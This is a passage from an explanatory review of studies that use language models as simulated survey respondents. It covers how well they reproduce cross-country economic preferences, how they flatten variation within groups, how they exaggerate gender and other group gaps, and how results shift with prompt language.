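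He and colleagues have no human answers to the same question, so their results show how models distinguish between countries but not whether they do so correctly. Some difference is reasonable, because an hour's delay costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings. The measurement also has limitations. GLM-5.2's average for Africa is almost at the $1 minimum, so its real switching point may be lower. All offers were in dollars, which buy more in poor countries. Under one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3's switching point was $25 for everybody.

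Income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 valued an hour of time in every South American country at less than the country's GDP would predict. An agent built on either model could accept too little on behalf of a Brazilian user, who would have no easy way to notice.

### Why do richer countries fare better?

The virtual GPS study also looked at where the simulation works better, using the correlation between real and simulated scores in each country and the average absolute difference between them. The correlation was higher and the difference smaller in countries with a higher GDP per capita or a higher score on the ICT Development Index, a United Nations measure of digital connectivity. Population and the number of internet users had little or no relationship with either measure.

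These effects are smaller than they sound. Take a country ten times as rich as another. The regressions imply a correlation that is higher by

0.009 × ln(10) ≈ 0.02

which hardly matters. The average error is smaller by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is more substantial. But even with the model and the preference taken into account, development explains less than a tenth of the variation in errors, so a country's wealth says little about how well a simulation will do there.

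The team took its candidate explanations from research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power and more text. It used GDP and digital development to represent computing power, and population and internet users to represent the amount of text. On this reading, of the two, only computing power matters.

That reading is hard to accept. Developers train one model for all countries, so they don't use separate amounts of computing power for Finland and Uganda. The number of internet users is a poor measure of how much text about a country is in the training data. Small rich countries publish many books, statistics and surveys per person, and people in large poor countries often write online in a language they share with other countries. A fairer test would count the text about each country directly.

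Some of the pattern could arise even if a model had equally good information about every country. Among real people, differences in preferences between women and men are larger in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.64 between the size of the difference and log GDP per capita. Only three of the eight versions reproduce this. Suppose a model makes women less willing to take risks by the same amount everywhere. By the formula for two groups of equal size, the correlation between simulated and real scores can be at most 0.05 when the real gap is 0.1 standard deviations, and at most 0.15 when the gap is 0.3. The model would score better in rich countries because sex predicts preferences better there.

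This can't explain why the errors in country *averages* are also smaller for richer countries. A more natural explanation for those errors is that models portray an ordinary person as resembling someone from a rich country, though the regressions don't test this.

A smaller study complicates the link with wealth. *Beyond WEIRD* compared human respondents in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with participants simulated by GPT-4, a 2023 model. The questions covered sustainability, women's employment and financial literacy, which is knowledge rather than a preference. In all three countries the average simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones, but across the full set of questions the correlations between simulated and human answers tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states. Both states are rich and have good digital infrastructure, so poverty and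 poor connectivity can't explain the weaker correlations.

GPT-4 also made its simulated participants more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, and this error was smaller for the Gulf states than for the United States. An estimate of how many people understand interest rates might therefore have been less accurate for Americans, even though the model tracked their pattern of answers better.

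### Giving the model a culture to read

If a model has too little information about a population, a researcher can supply what is missing. González Bonorino and colleagues did this for six small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Aché of Paraguay, and the Machiguenga, Tsimané and Yanomami of the Amazon region.

Their program searched Google for the characteristics of each people, downloaded the top results and cut them into overlapping pieces of 2,000 words. It then picked the pieces most relevant to topics such as kinship, values and the economy, and a language model condensed them into a cultural profile of a few hundred words. Common sources included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. They gave the profile to ChatGPT 3.5, which already had stronger successors, and instructed it to answer as a representative member of the society.

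These synthetic cultural agents played the dictator and ultimatum games for a day's wage. Each agent answered yes or no 100 times to each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, rather than naming an amount. The researchers conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble real people wherever field data exist. The table compares some of the agents' answers with those data.

| Society | Most common real gift, dictator game | Agent agrees to give nothing | Real rejection rate, ultimatum game | Agent rejects offers of 10–30% |
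|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 0–10% | 7% | 24% | 77% |
| Orma | 50% | 11% | 4% | 72% |
| Tsimané | 50% | 21% | 0% | 68% |
| Machiguenga | no data | 20% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Aché | no data | 3% | 0% | 73% |
| Yanomami | no data | 1% | no data | 91% |

The best support for the claim comes from the Hadza. In the field they reject more offers than the other four societies with data, and the Hadza agent also rejects more than the agents for those societies. It rejects low offers significantly more often than the Machiguenga agent. The article also reports a significant difference from the Tsimané agent, but its table of pairwise tests shows none (*p* = 0.31 after correction for multiple comparisons).

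In other respects, it is hard to see a resemblance between the agents and the real societies. The real Aché rejected no offers, while the Aché agent rejected about three-quarters of low offers. Real proposers in the five societies most often offered between 15% and 50%, but every agent agreed to offer 60% at least as often as any other share. The agents' order of generosity in the dictator game is also wrong. The real Hadza are the least generous of the three societies with data, but the Hadza agent was the least willing to give nothing.

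A deeper problem with the dictator results is that only 178 of 6,600 answers were yes, across all six agents and all splits. The reported differences between societies therefore rest on fewer than 3% of the answers. A real dictator has to choose some amount, so an agent that says no to giving nothing, half and everything hasn't made a decision. The prompt may be at fault, because it described each split as an experimenter's proposal and asked whether the agent accepted it.

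Each society has one profile, and the 100 repetitions vary only through the randomness of the model. A significant difference between two societies therefore shows only that two texts lead to different answers. Two profiles of the same people, written from different web pages, might produce answers that differ just as much, and comparing them would be an easy and useful control.

The agents may also be reproducing published results. Researchers published the field experiments between 2000 and 2008, so the results could easily have entered the training data, and a web search could have brought them into the profiles. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule this out, but they argue that an agent that represents its society better is useful even if it relies partly on memorized results.

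The agents match the field data too poorly for leaked results to be much of a concern. An agent that had recalled the Aché data would probably not have turned down so many low offers. A convincing test would record the agent's answers for a society that no one has studied in these games, and then run the experiment in the field, as the researchers propose. Their Yanomami agent turned down 91% of low offers, a prediction that such an experiment could check.

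## Do personas from one group vary as much as real people?

Real people who share a country, sex and age differ widely in their preferences, but personas with the same traits give much more similar answers. Researchers call this flattening and have found it in models from both 2023 and 2026.

### Where the variation lies

The variance of a set of answers splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

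Most of the variation in the GPS is within countries, since nationality accounts for only about a tenth of the variation among individuals. Flattening means that a simulation produces too little variation within groups. The simulation can also exaggerate the differences between groups, and the total variation may then look almost right.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) found this in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They drew 14,000 respondents from round 11 of the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built a persona from each respondent's attributes, including personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. They then measured how well the same attributes predicted the real and the simulated answers. In the table, the variance of the real answers is set to 1. The models' figures in the first and last rows are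 approximate because they are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Variance | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Left among people with the same profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Among people with the same profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers have only a third of the human variance, even though the first row alone shows hardly any flattening for this model. GPT-5-mini's answers have about a fifth of the human variance.

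Noise in people's answers can't account for the difference. Real answers may contain a lot of carelessness and passing moods, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce, so Suchecki and Florès repeated the comparison assuming that up to half of the human variance is noise. If half is noise, the persona would explain 0.192/0.5, or 38%, of the stable part, compared with about 70% of the variance in the models' answers.

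Simulated people's answers also vary along fewer independent dimensions than real people's. The participation ratio estimates the number of these dimensions. With 15 questions, it would be 15 if the answers to different questions were unrelated and varied equally, and 1 if a single dimension determined them all. It was 9.7 for the real respondents, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

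### Counting distinct answers

For economic preferences, the broadest evidence comes from *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (the virtual GPS), whose answers date from August 2024 to October 2025. For each country, preference and model version, the team calculated

diversity ratio = number of distinct simulated scores / number of distinct real scores

A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated respondents produced as many different scores as the real ones. The average ratio was 0.252, and all 48 combinations of a preference and a model version were significantly below 1. Altruism had the lowest average, 0.099. In Botswana, all 580 people simulated by DeepSeek V3 received the same altruism score, whatever their age, sex or mathematical ability. The highest ratio for trust was 0.647, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used about seven of the eleven possible answers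 in a typical country.

The printed averages don't fit together. They are 0.214 for risk-taking, 0.416 for patience, 0.142 for negative reciprocity, 0.163 for positive reciprocity, 0.099 for altruism and 0.252 for trust. The average of these six numbers is 0.214, not 0.252. The figure for trust is identical to the overall average, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. If the overall average is right, trust should be

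6 × 0.252 − (0.214 + 0.416 + 0.142 + 0.163 + 0.099) ≈ 0.48

This would fit the team's remark that the ratios are generally below 0.5, with trust as the exception. But the overall average could also be the wrong number. Either way, the simulated respondents vary far less than the real ones.

Counting distinct values is a crude way to measure variety because it ignores how many people chose each value and how far apart the values are. If 990 of 1,000 simulated people rate their trust at 7 and the other ten each choose a different one of the remaining values, all eleven values occur and the ratio is 1, although nearly everyone agrees. If half the people chose 0 and the other half 10, the ratio would be at most 0.18 in a country where real people use the whole scale, but the standard deviation would be 5, compared with 3.2 for answers spread evenly over all eleven values.

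The ratio is also biased downward for preferences measured with several questions. The patience score combines 32 levels from the money questions with 11 possible self-ratings, which allows 352 combinations. A model that used half the values on each part could produce only a quarter of these combinations. The GPS fills in missing answers with estimates, which can add values to the human count that no simulated respondent could produce. Trust is measured with a single question and avoids both problems, so its ratio is the most informative.

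Simulated people from richer countries were less diverse on average, even though the simulation was slightly more accurate for those countries. Perhaps the models learned a more definite pattern for a typical Swede than for a typical Malawian and produce answers close to it more often, but the team didn't test this.

### Two people from the same cell

A better measure is how often two people with the same demographic traits give the same answer. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* on much newer models, which they ran between August and October 2026. Their 640 Korean personas came from a set like the American one that Cook and colleagues used. There were four personas for each of 160 combinations of sex, age group, education and region, and each persona had its own written life story. The questions concerned policy rather than economic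 preferences.

The personas answered three environmental questions from a questionnaire that 3,008 real Koreans had answered in 2025. For each question, they picked a first and second choice from eight or nine options. The table gives the probability that two members of the same cell picked the same pair.

| Question | Real people | GPT-6-sol | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to solve environmental problems | 3.7% | 46.3% | 50.8% |
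| Climate strategy | 5.3% | 46.7% | 92.9% |
| Climate technology | 7.6% | 46.9% | 60.5% |

Nine options allow 36 different pairs if the order doesn't matter, so two people choosing at random would pick the same pair 2.8% of the time. On the first question, real people who share four demographic traits agree only slightly more often (3.7%). Their answers are about as varied as if each person drew from 27 equally popular pairs (1/0.037), while GPT-6-sol's are about as varied as if drawn from two.

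Unlike a count of distinct values, this probability doesn't systematically grow or shrink with sample size. The real people were grouped into slightly narrower cells, with seven regions instead of five, which should if anything have made the people in each cell more alike. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because Jang and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 0, so all the variation had to come from the personas rather than from chance.

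Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the six economic preferences. It would be easy to make for trust, since each trust score is a single answer.

### Why are simulated people so alike?

One suspected cause is that models are trained to produce likely text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that this training rewards the more likely answer and so erases differences within a group. In July and August 2023, they tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They prompted each model to answer open questions, for example about immigration, as a member of an American demographic group, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. They collected 100 answers for each group and question and compared them with answers from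 real members of the group.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to cover only three points of a five-point scale. (People placed their own answers on this scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which may explain part of that result. The measures based on wording and meaning don't have this problem.)

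These results are convincing for models of that period, but the explanation is incomplete. Suppose that a share *p* of a group's texts express one view, and the model assigns it the probability *q*. Training minimises the expected loss

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 for a model that also says 0.7, and 0.93 for one that says 0.95. Likelihood training therefore punishes a model for overstating the majority. The minority view disappears if the program then always picks the most probable answer, or if later training changes the probabilities.

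Models give typical answers. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average human answer for each profile. These estimates correlated more strongly with the answers of Gemini (0.59) and GPT-5-mini (0.55) than with those of the real people with those profiles (0.44).

The second possible cause is preference training, a later stage in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that human raters or another model prefer. A common form of this training would ideally multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their ratings and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier probabilities. If a considerate answer starts at 60% and a selfish one at 40%, and Δ/β is 3, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 30, which gives the considerate answer a probability of 97%.

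Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 experiment by Kirk and co-authors, in which preference training reduced the variety of a model's output compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They note that this result makes preference training a plausible cause of the flattening in their own two models but doesn't prove it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also flattened groups, even though its developers had removed moralising answers from the training examples. This is some evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but the model was still chat-tuned, and the study did not include a base model for comparison.

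The personas may instead contain too little detail. That limits how well a simulation can match individuals, but it doesn't explain flattening by itself. A model that chose each answer as often as real women do would reproduce their full spread even if every persona were identical. Personas with little detail produce uniform answers only when the model also keeps choosing the typical answer.

The Korean results support the same conclusion. Although personas in the same cell had different life stories, GPT-6-sol gave the same pair of options for almost half of the possible matches. In a simpler version with two positions per question, the life stories also didn't bring the overall shares closer to the real ones. The average error was 31 percentage points with life stories and 30 with demographic traits alone.

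### Does a higher temperature bring the variety back?

A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more frequent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested GPT-4 at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 to see whether this would make its answers as varied as those of real people. Its wording became as varied only at 1.4, where the model produced nonsense, and its answers still fell short on the other three measures.

Jang and colleagues repeated the two-position survey with GPT-6-sol at a temperature of 1, and the average error remained 31 points. They also replaced the detailed personas with a prompt telling the model only that it was a South Korean citizen, and asked each question 80 times at the same temperature. When asked whether the government should support families with tax benefits or with cash, the model chose cash all 80 times, although 56% of respondents in the human survey preferred tax benefits.

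This is hard to repair by raising the temperature. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 99% and the other 1%, while 61% of real people choose the first. A temperature of 1.4 lowers the 99% to 96%. Reaching 61% would take a temperature of about 10, far beyond the point at which GPT-4's output stopped making sense. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so it cannot correct a model that favours the wrong option. In the question about tax benefits, where the model does this, the share choosing tax benefits could approach 50% but not reach 56%.

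Simulated answers can vary as much as real ones but in the wrong way. Answers within a real group vary partly because people have lasting differences and partly because each person's answers change. A woman who takes risks this week, for example, will usually take them again next week. Raising the model's temperature adds only variation within each persona's answers, because it makes each simulated woman take risks on one question and avoid them on the next.

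*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tests for this by comparing personas' repeated answers with those of real people surveyed twice, ten days apart. A higher temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes and added backstories made the correlations between unrelated opinions more realistic, but they did so by making each persona answer more randomly. With these changes, personas run on a Qwen model were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people, and opinions in the simulated panel changed about twice as much as in the real one. When the researchers made the personas answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

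Suchecki and Florès found too little random variation in personas' answers. When the same persona answered repeatedly, the variance was only 12% of that among real people around the typical answer for their profile. More randomness could raise that figure, but it would not give any persona consistent traits of its own. For GPS scores, it would also be inefficient, because random variation partly cancels out when several answers are combined into one score.

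### What goes wrong as a result

Flattening makes confidence intervals too narrow, and it can also ruin the study that a simulation is meant to prepare. Horton and colleagues suggest using simulated data to decide how many participants to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

people in each group. In the earlier dictator game example, women give four tokens more than men, with a standard deviation of 22 among real players and 5 among simulated ones. The simulated data suggest recruiting 25 people of each sex, when the study really needs about 475. With 25 of each, the researcher would detect the difference only about one time in ten.

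Minority views within a group can disappear altogether among personas, and majority views can become rare. Jang and colleagues tested personas on six models from four developers, using the question about tax benefits and cash. In every model, between 89% and 98% of the personas preferred cash, while most real respondents did not. Because the models agreed, comparing them would not have revealed the error.

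Such losses matter most for people who are already stereotyped. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the same difficulty, that people ignore one's pronouns. Real respondents differed, and one explained that they use both "he" and "they". In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open chat models on American answers to the World Values Survey and found that personas disproportionately distorted the answers of underrepresented subgroups.

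Predictions also fail when an outcome depends on people far from the average. Suppose a risky investment appeals only to people whose willingness to take risks is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. If this willingness follows a bell curve, the investment appeals to 6.7% of real people, or about 67,000 in a city of a million adults. A simulation with the right average but half the standard deviation would predict about 1,350 people.

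The same problem affects bargaining. In the ultimatum game, the best offer for a selfish proposer depends on how many people would reject each amount. If nearly every simulated responder accepts 30%, that offer looks safe, even if one real person in five would turn it down.

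## Are the differences between groups exaggerated or stereotyped?

Simulations often exaggerate the differences between groups, especially how much more generous and trusting women are than men. Some of this exaggeration may come from flattening, which means that simulated answers vary too little. Researchers usually measure a gap relative to the spread of individual answers, so a smaller spread makes the same gap look larger.

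A simulated difference between groups can have the right direction but the wrong size, or it can have the wrong direction, as when several models portray people who are good at maths as less trusting. A simulation can also portray a group as outsiders imagine it, whether or not the outsiders are right. Detecting this requires knowing both what people believe about the group and how its members behave.

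### How large are the simulated gaps?

The next table gives regression coefficients from *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (the virtual GPS), whose answers date from August 2024 to October 2025. Each coefficient is the effect of sex, or of one more point in self-rated maths, holding the other traits and country constant.

| Model version | Altruism, women minus men | Trust, women minus men | Risk-taking, women minus men | Altruism, per point in maths | Risk-taking, per point in maths |
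|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.18 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.28 | +0.26 | −0.16 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini, English prompts | +0.36 | +0.44 | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.24 | +0.25 | −0.30 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.35 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.45 | +0.19 | −0.34 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
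| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.38 | +0.24 | −0.23 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.24 | +0.32 | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.20 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.10 means that a random woman is more altruistic than a comparable man about 53% of the time. With GPT-4o's gap of 0.42, the figure is 62%.

The simulations exaggerate the effect of self-rated maths ability even more. Among real people, someone who rates their maths at 8 is about a quarter of a standard deviation more willing to take risks than a similar person who rates theirs at 3. In the simulations, the difference is about one standard deviation.

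Some of this excess may arise because real people rate themselves carelessly. The resulting noise weakens the relationship between their ratings and other measures, while a model treats the rating in its prompt as accurate. But if only 60% of the variation in real ratings reflected lasting differences (a figure made up for illustration), the corrected human effect would be 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08, which is still less than half of the smallest simulated effect.

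The models don't exaggerate every difference between groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows no sex difference in risk-taking, and its simulated women are more willing than its simulated men to punish unfairness (+0.13), whereas real women are less willing than real men (−0.14).

### How much of the excess is flattening?

The virtual GPS team also measured the sex gap separately in each of 74 countries, after standardising every preference within the country. All eight versions overstated women's altruism relative to men's, by 0.06 to 0.45 standard deviations, and seven overstated women's relative trust, by 0.18 to 0.44. The team concludes that most models amplify sex differences in altruism and trust.

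If the team divided each model's scores by their own spread, rather than the spread of the real scores, part of this excess comes from flattening. In the earlier dictator game example, the same four-token gap was 0.18 standard deviations among real players and 0.80 among simulated ones, whose choices varied less.

Whether GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerates the gender difference in altruism depends on the method of analysis. In the regression that pools all countries, simulated women are more altruistic than simulated men by 0.09, slightly less than the real difference, but the analysis within countries overstates the difference. Standardisation can also affect the pooled result, because the GPS procedure standardises the scores too, though across all countries at once.

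The coefficients in the table can partly distinguish real exaggeration from the effect of a narrow spread, which multiplies the effects of all traits on a given preference by the same factor. In Gemini 2.0 Flash's altruism scores, the effect of sex is 4.5 times too large and that of maths about four times. A narrow spread alone could produce this, but so could real exaggeration of both effects by the same factor. In GPT-4o's altruism scores, the effect of sex is about four times too large and that of maths only twice. A narrow spread can't explain this difference, so GPT-4o must overstate the importance of sex relative to maths.

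For risk-taking, the pattern is reversed in all eight versions. The effect of maths is about four times its real size, while the effect of sex is never more than twice its real size. If flattening explained the whole excess for maths, then before standardisation GPT-4o's simulated women would differ from its simulated men only about half as much as real women differ from real men. So the models may exaggerate the timidity of people who are bad at maths more than that of women.

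Researchers could settle whether the simulated differences are exaggerated if they had the average and spread of the original answers, such as the sum donated out of €1,000, for real and simulated respondents of each country and sex. They could then express the real and simulated gaps in euros or scale points, or divide both by the spread of the human answers. The individual answers behind most GPS scores aren't public. But trust is measured with a single question, so its eleven possible scores correspond to the eleven possible answers, and researchers could already compare the trust gaps in scale points.

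### Do national stereotypes make it worse?

The team then asked whether the excess is larger in countries with stronger gender stereotypes. It measured stereotypes with an index that combines three international measures of gender inequality with agreement with four World Values Survey statements, such as "men make better political leaders than women do". The team subtracted the real sex gap from the simulated one in each country, then correlated these differences with the index.

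In countries with stronger stereotypes, all eight versions portrayed women as less risk-taking, less patient, less vengeful and more altruistic than the real gender gap would imply. Seven of the eight did the same for positive reciprocity and for trust, portraying women as more grateful and more trusting. The team suggests that the models encode each country's gender norms.

A simpler explanation is that real women and men differ more in countries with greater gender equality, as the economists Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle found in 2018. Suppose a model makes women 0.40 more altruistic than men everywhere. If the real gap is 0.20 in an equal country and 0.05 in an unequal one, the model exaggerates it by 0.20 in the first and 0.35 in the second. The exaggeration is larger where stereotypes are stronger, even though the model treats both countries identically.

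The team's own results support this reading for most versions, because the simulated gaps, taken by themselves, show no clear relation to the index. GPT-4o mini with English prompts is the exception. Its simulated women differ more from men in risk-taking, negative reciprocity and altruism where stereotypes are stronger, so this version may well have absorbed something about national norms. (The team also lists it among the versions that reproduce Falk and Hermle's opposite pattern. That result uses a statistical summary of the six gaps whose sign is arbitrary unless researchers fix it, so the success may be an artefact.)

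### Beliefs about women, or their behaviour?

Many people also overestimate how much more generous women are than men. Exley, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Believed Gender Differences in Social Preferences*, had 382 British undergraduates and 400 online participants play economic games and guess what others had chosen. Participants earned money for accurate guesses. Each game offered two options, one more generous or equal than the other. In the dictator game, for example, players could split ten points evenly or keep them all. The table shows the share of women and men who chose the more generous or trusting option, and the average guess.

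| Game and participants | Women, actual | Men, actual | Women, guessed | Men, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, students | 32% | 32% | 32% | 23% |
| Dictator game, online | 60% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| Trust game, students | 25% | 24% | 31% | 23% |
| Trust game, online | 43% | 44% | 44% | 32% |

Exley and colleagues tested seven games in two versions each, one with the player's own money at stake and one in which the player decided for others. With two groups of participants, this gave 28 comparisons. People expected women to choose the more generous or equal option more often in all 28, by 8 to 13 percentage points. The actual difference was statistically significant in only four, and in two of those men chose that option more often. People overstated the gap in 26 of the 28 comparisons. The online dictator game is one of the few cases where they guessed the gap about right,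 though their guesses were much too low for both sexes.

Studies disagree about which gender people misjudge. In these games, people almost always underestimated men. In *Gender differences in altruism* (2016), observers guessed men's donations in a dictator game correctly but overestimated women's, although women did give more than men.

The models' sex gaps suggest that they might copy such beliefs. Exley and colleagues' online participants also rated women and men from 0 to 10 on altruism, and rated women 1.64 points higher on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an assumed figure), the believed gap is about 0.66 standard deviations. GPT-4o's gap of 0.42 is a little over halfway from the real gap to the believed one. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, and flattening may have inflated the model's figure.

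This explanation doesn't fit the age differences. When the researchers asked about groups defined by sex, age and income, participants expected a difference of 8.2 percentage points between women and men, but only 1.6 between the youngest group and those aged 45 or over. GPT-4o makes 60-year-olds more altruistic than 20-year-olds by 0.48, which is larger than its difference between women and men. If GPT-4o learned this age difference from people's beliefs, those people had different beliefs from these participants.

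The dictator game results don't fit the stereotype either. People expect women to be more generous in this kind of game, but in Ma's experiment GPT-4o personas of both sexes gave about the same. So how the model portrays women depends on how one asks. Researchers could test for stereotyping directly by having people guess how women and men answered each of the six sets of GPS questions, then checking whether the simulated gaps follow the guesses or the real answers when the two differ.

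### Caricature in open text

Most work on caricature concerns what personas write rather than the numbers they choose. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed two scores for caricature and applied them to GPT-4, which many other models have since overtaken. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts on each topic for each of 15 personas, in formats such as online forum comments.

The first score, individuation, measures how accurately a simple program can tell a persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person". Guessing would be right half the time. Groups may really hold different views, so a high score is not necessarily a fault. The score also rises as the texts vary less, just as a standardised gap does. In simulated interviews, the texts varied so little that the program was over 95% accurate for every persona.

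The second score, exaggeration, asks whether a text is about the topic or about the persona's identity. Software turns every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cheng and colleagues then find the direction *V* that leads from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and measure how closely texts point that way, using the cosine of the angle:

exaggeration = [cos(*S*, *V*) − cos(*T*, *V*)] / [cos(*P*, *V*) − cos(*T*, *V*)]

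*S* stands for the persona's texts on the topic, *T* for texts on the topic by an unspecified person, and *P* for the persona's texts on no particular topic. If the cosines for *S*, *T* and *P* are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the persona's texts on the topic resemble an unspecified person's, while a score of 1 means they resemble the texts the persona writes when given no topic.

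In the forum, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. When asked about computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote mainly about identity. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and "Finance and Business" was among the five worst. Answers to interview questions, which are closer to a survey, scored about as low as posts on specific forum topics.

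Personas of women and men had the lowest scores, but this is only partly reassuring because a low score can miss a stereotype. When no topic was set, GPT-4 had a woman praise her new vacuum cleaner. The method compares a model's outputs only with each other, so it can't show whether the model portrays a group accurately. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language models, has the same limit because it reuses the two scores as a test task.

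Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with real people in *A Tale of Two Identities*. They asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their values and their average day. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using personas matched to the participants. The participants' answers centered on words such as "people", "work" and "like", whatever their race. The models' answers for minority groups featured "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). These answers were also more cheerful than those of the real participants. A program that rates the tone of a text gave the Hispanic personas' answers an average of 0.81 and the real Hispanic participants' answers 0.48.

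The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a prompt that begins "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" implies that race matters for the answer, and the human questionnaire had no such opening. A useful control would be to remind human participants of their race before they answer. Persona prompts for economic games have the same problem, since stating a person's sex suggests that the researcher expects it to make a difference.

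### Do personas resemble outsiders' imitations?

In their 2023 experiments, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also asked people outside each group to answer as they imagined a member would. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to the members' own answers.

They attribute this to the training text. People seldom state their sex or race when they write about something else, so a model can't easily connect most of what a group's members write with the group. When a text does name the group, the author is often describing it from outside. A persona prompt also names the group, so it may lead the model to draw on those descriptions.

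These results come from 2023 models answering open-ended questions, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with economic preferences. A test of generosity would have to compare the model's answers with group members' answers about themselves, not with their opinions of the group. Exley and colleagues found that women believe at least as strongly as men do that women are more generous, so a model could reproduce women's beliefs about women in general and still get individual women's choices wrong.

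### What if the stereotype is true?

A simulated difference that matches a stereotype does not prove that the model is wrong, because some stereotypes reflect real average differences. Women score higher on altruism in the GPS and give more in most dictator games. A model that showed no difference between women and men would also be wrong, as GPT-4o was in its dictator games.

A small real difference can also create a strong stereotype. Suppose women's willingness to take risks is 0.17 standard deviations below men's and both follow a bell curve. Among people at least as willing to take risks as the top 1% of men, there would be about 16 men for every 10 women. Someone who thinks of gamblers and racing drivers will picture a man, although ordinary men and women hardly differ. A model that applies this stereotype to everyone exaggerates the difference, even though it gets the direction right.

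This defence of stereotypes applies only to the direction of the differences between groups. A bank that used these models to guess how much risk a particular customer would accept could badly misjudge her, because it would treat someone who is poor at maths as far more risk-averse than she probably is.

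## How far do results depend on wording, language and model?

A simulated difference between groups can shrink, grow or reverse when a researcher translates the prompt, reorders the answer options or switches to another model, even though these choices have nothing to do with the real people in those groups.

### The same model in two languages

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (the virtual GPS) ran GPT-4o mini once in the local languages, in August 2024, and once in English, in April and May 2025. The table shows the share of 74 countries in which simulated and real scores were positively correlated.

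| Preference | Local languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 97.3% | 100% |
| Patience | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Altruism | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Negative reciprocity | 87.8% | 98.6% |
| Positive reciprocity | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Trust | 83.8% | 36.5% |

English prompts did better on four preferences and far worse on trust. They also changed the size of some gaps between groups. Simulated 60-year-olds were more altruistic than simulated 20-year-olds by about 0.34 in the first run and 0.70 in the second, while real people of these ages hardly differ.

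GPT-4o mini reproduced 7 of the 35 published findings about differences between countries when prompted in English, and 1 when prompted in the local languages. English therefore seems to work better for these comparisons, but the six extra successes aren't independent. Three concern average patience, so a single shift in the countries' patience scores could have produced all three. Two more concern gender differences and depend on a statistical summary whose sign is arbitrary. Each run also reversed five findings. In the local languages, three of the five concerned patience, while in English, four concerned negative reciprocity.

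Language may not explain the whole change, because the two runs differed in other ways. They were almost nine months apart, and OpenAI may have altered the model in between. The script fault also removed self-ratings of 0 from the first run. This could matter most for trust, which depends on a single rating, but replacing zeros with other numbers seems more likely to weaken a correlation than to reverse it. The local-language versions were machine translations, so the effect of a clumsy Swahili sentence would be counted as an effect of Swahili.

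Countries where the real interviews were in English, such as Australia, serve as a check. The prompts there should have been the same in both runs, so any change in the results must come from the date, the script or chance.

### Patience and the future tense

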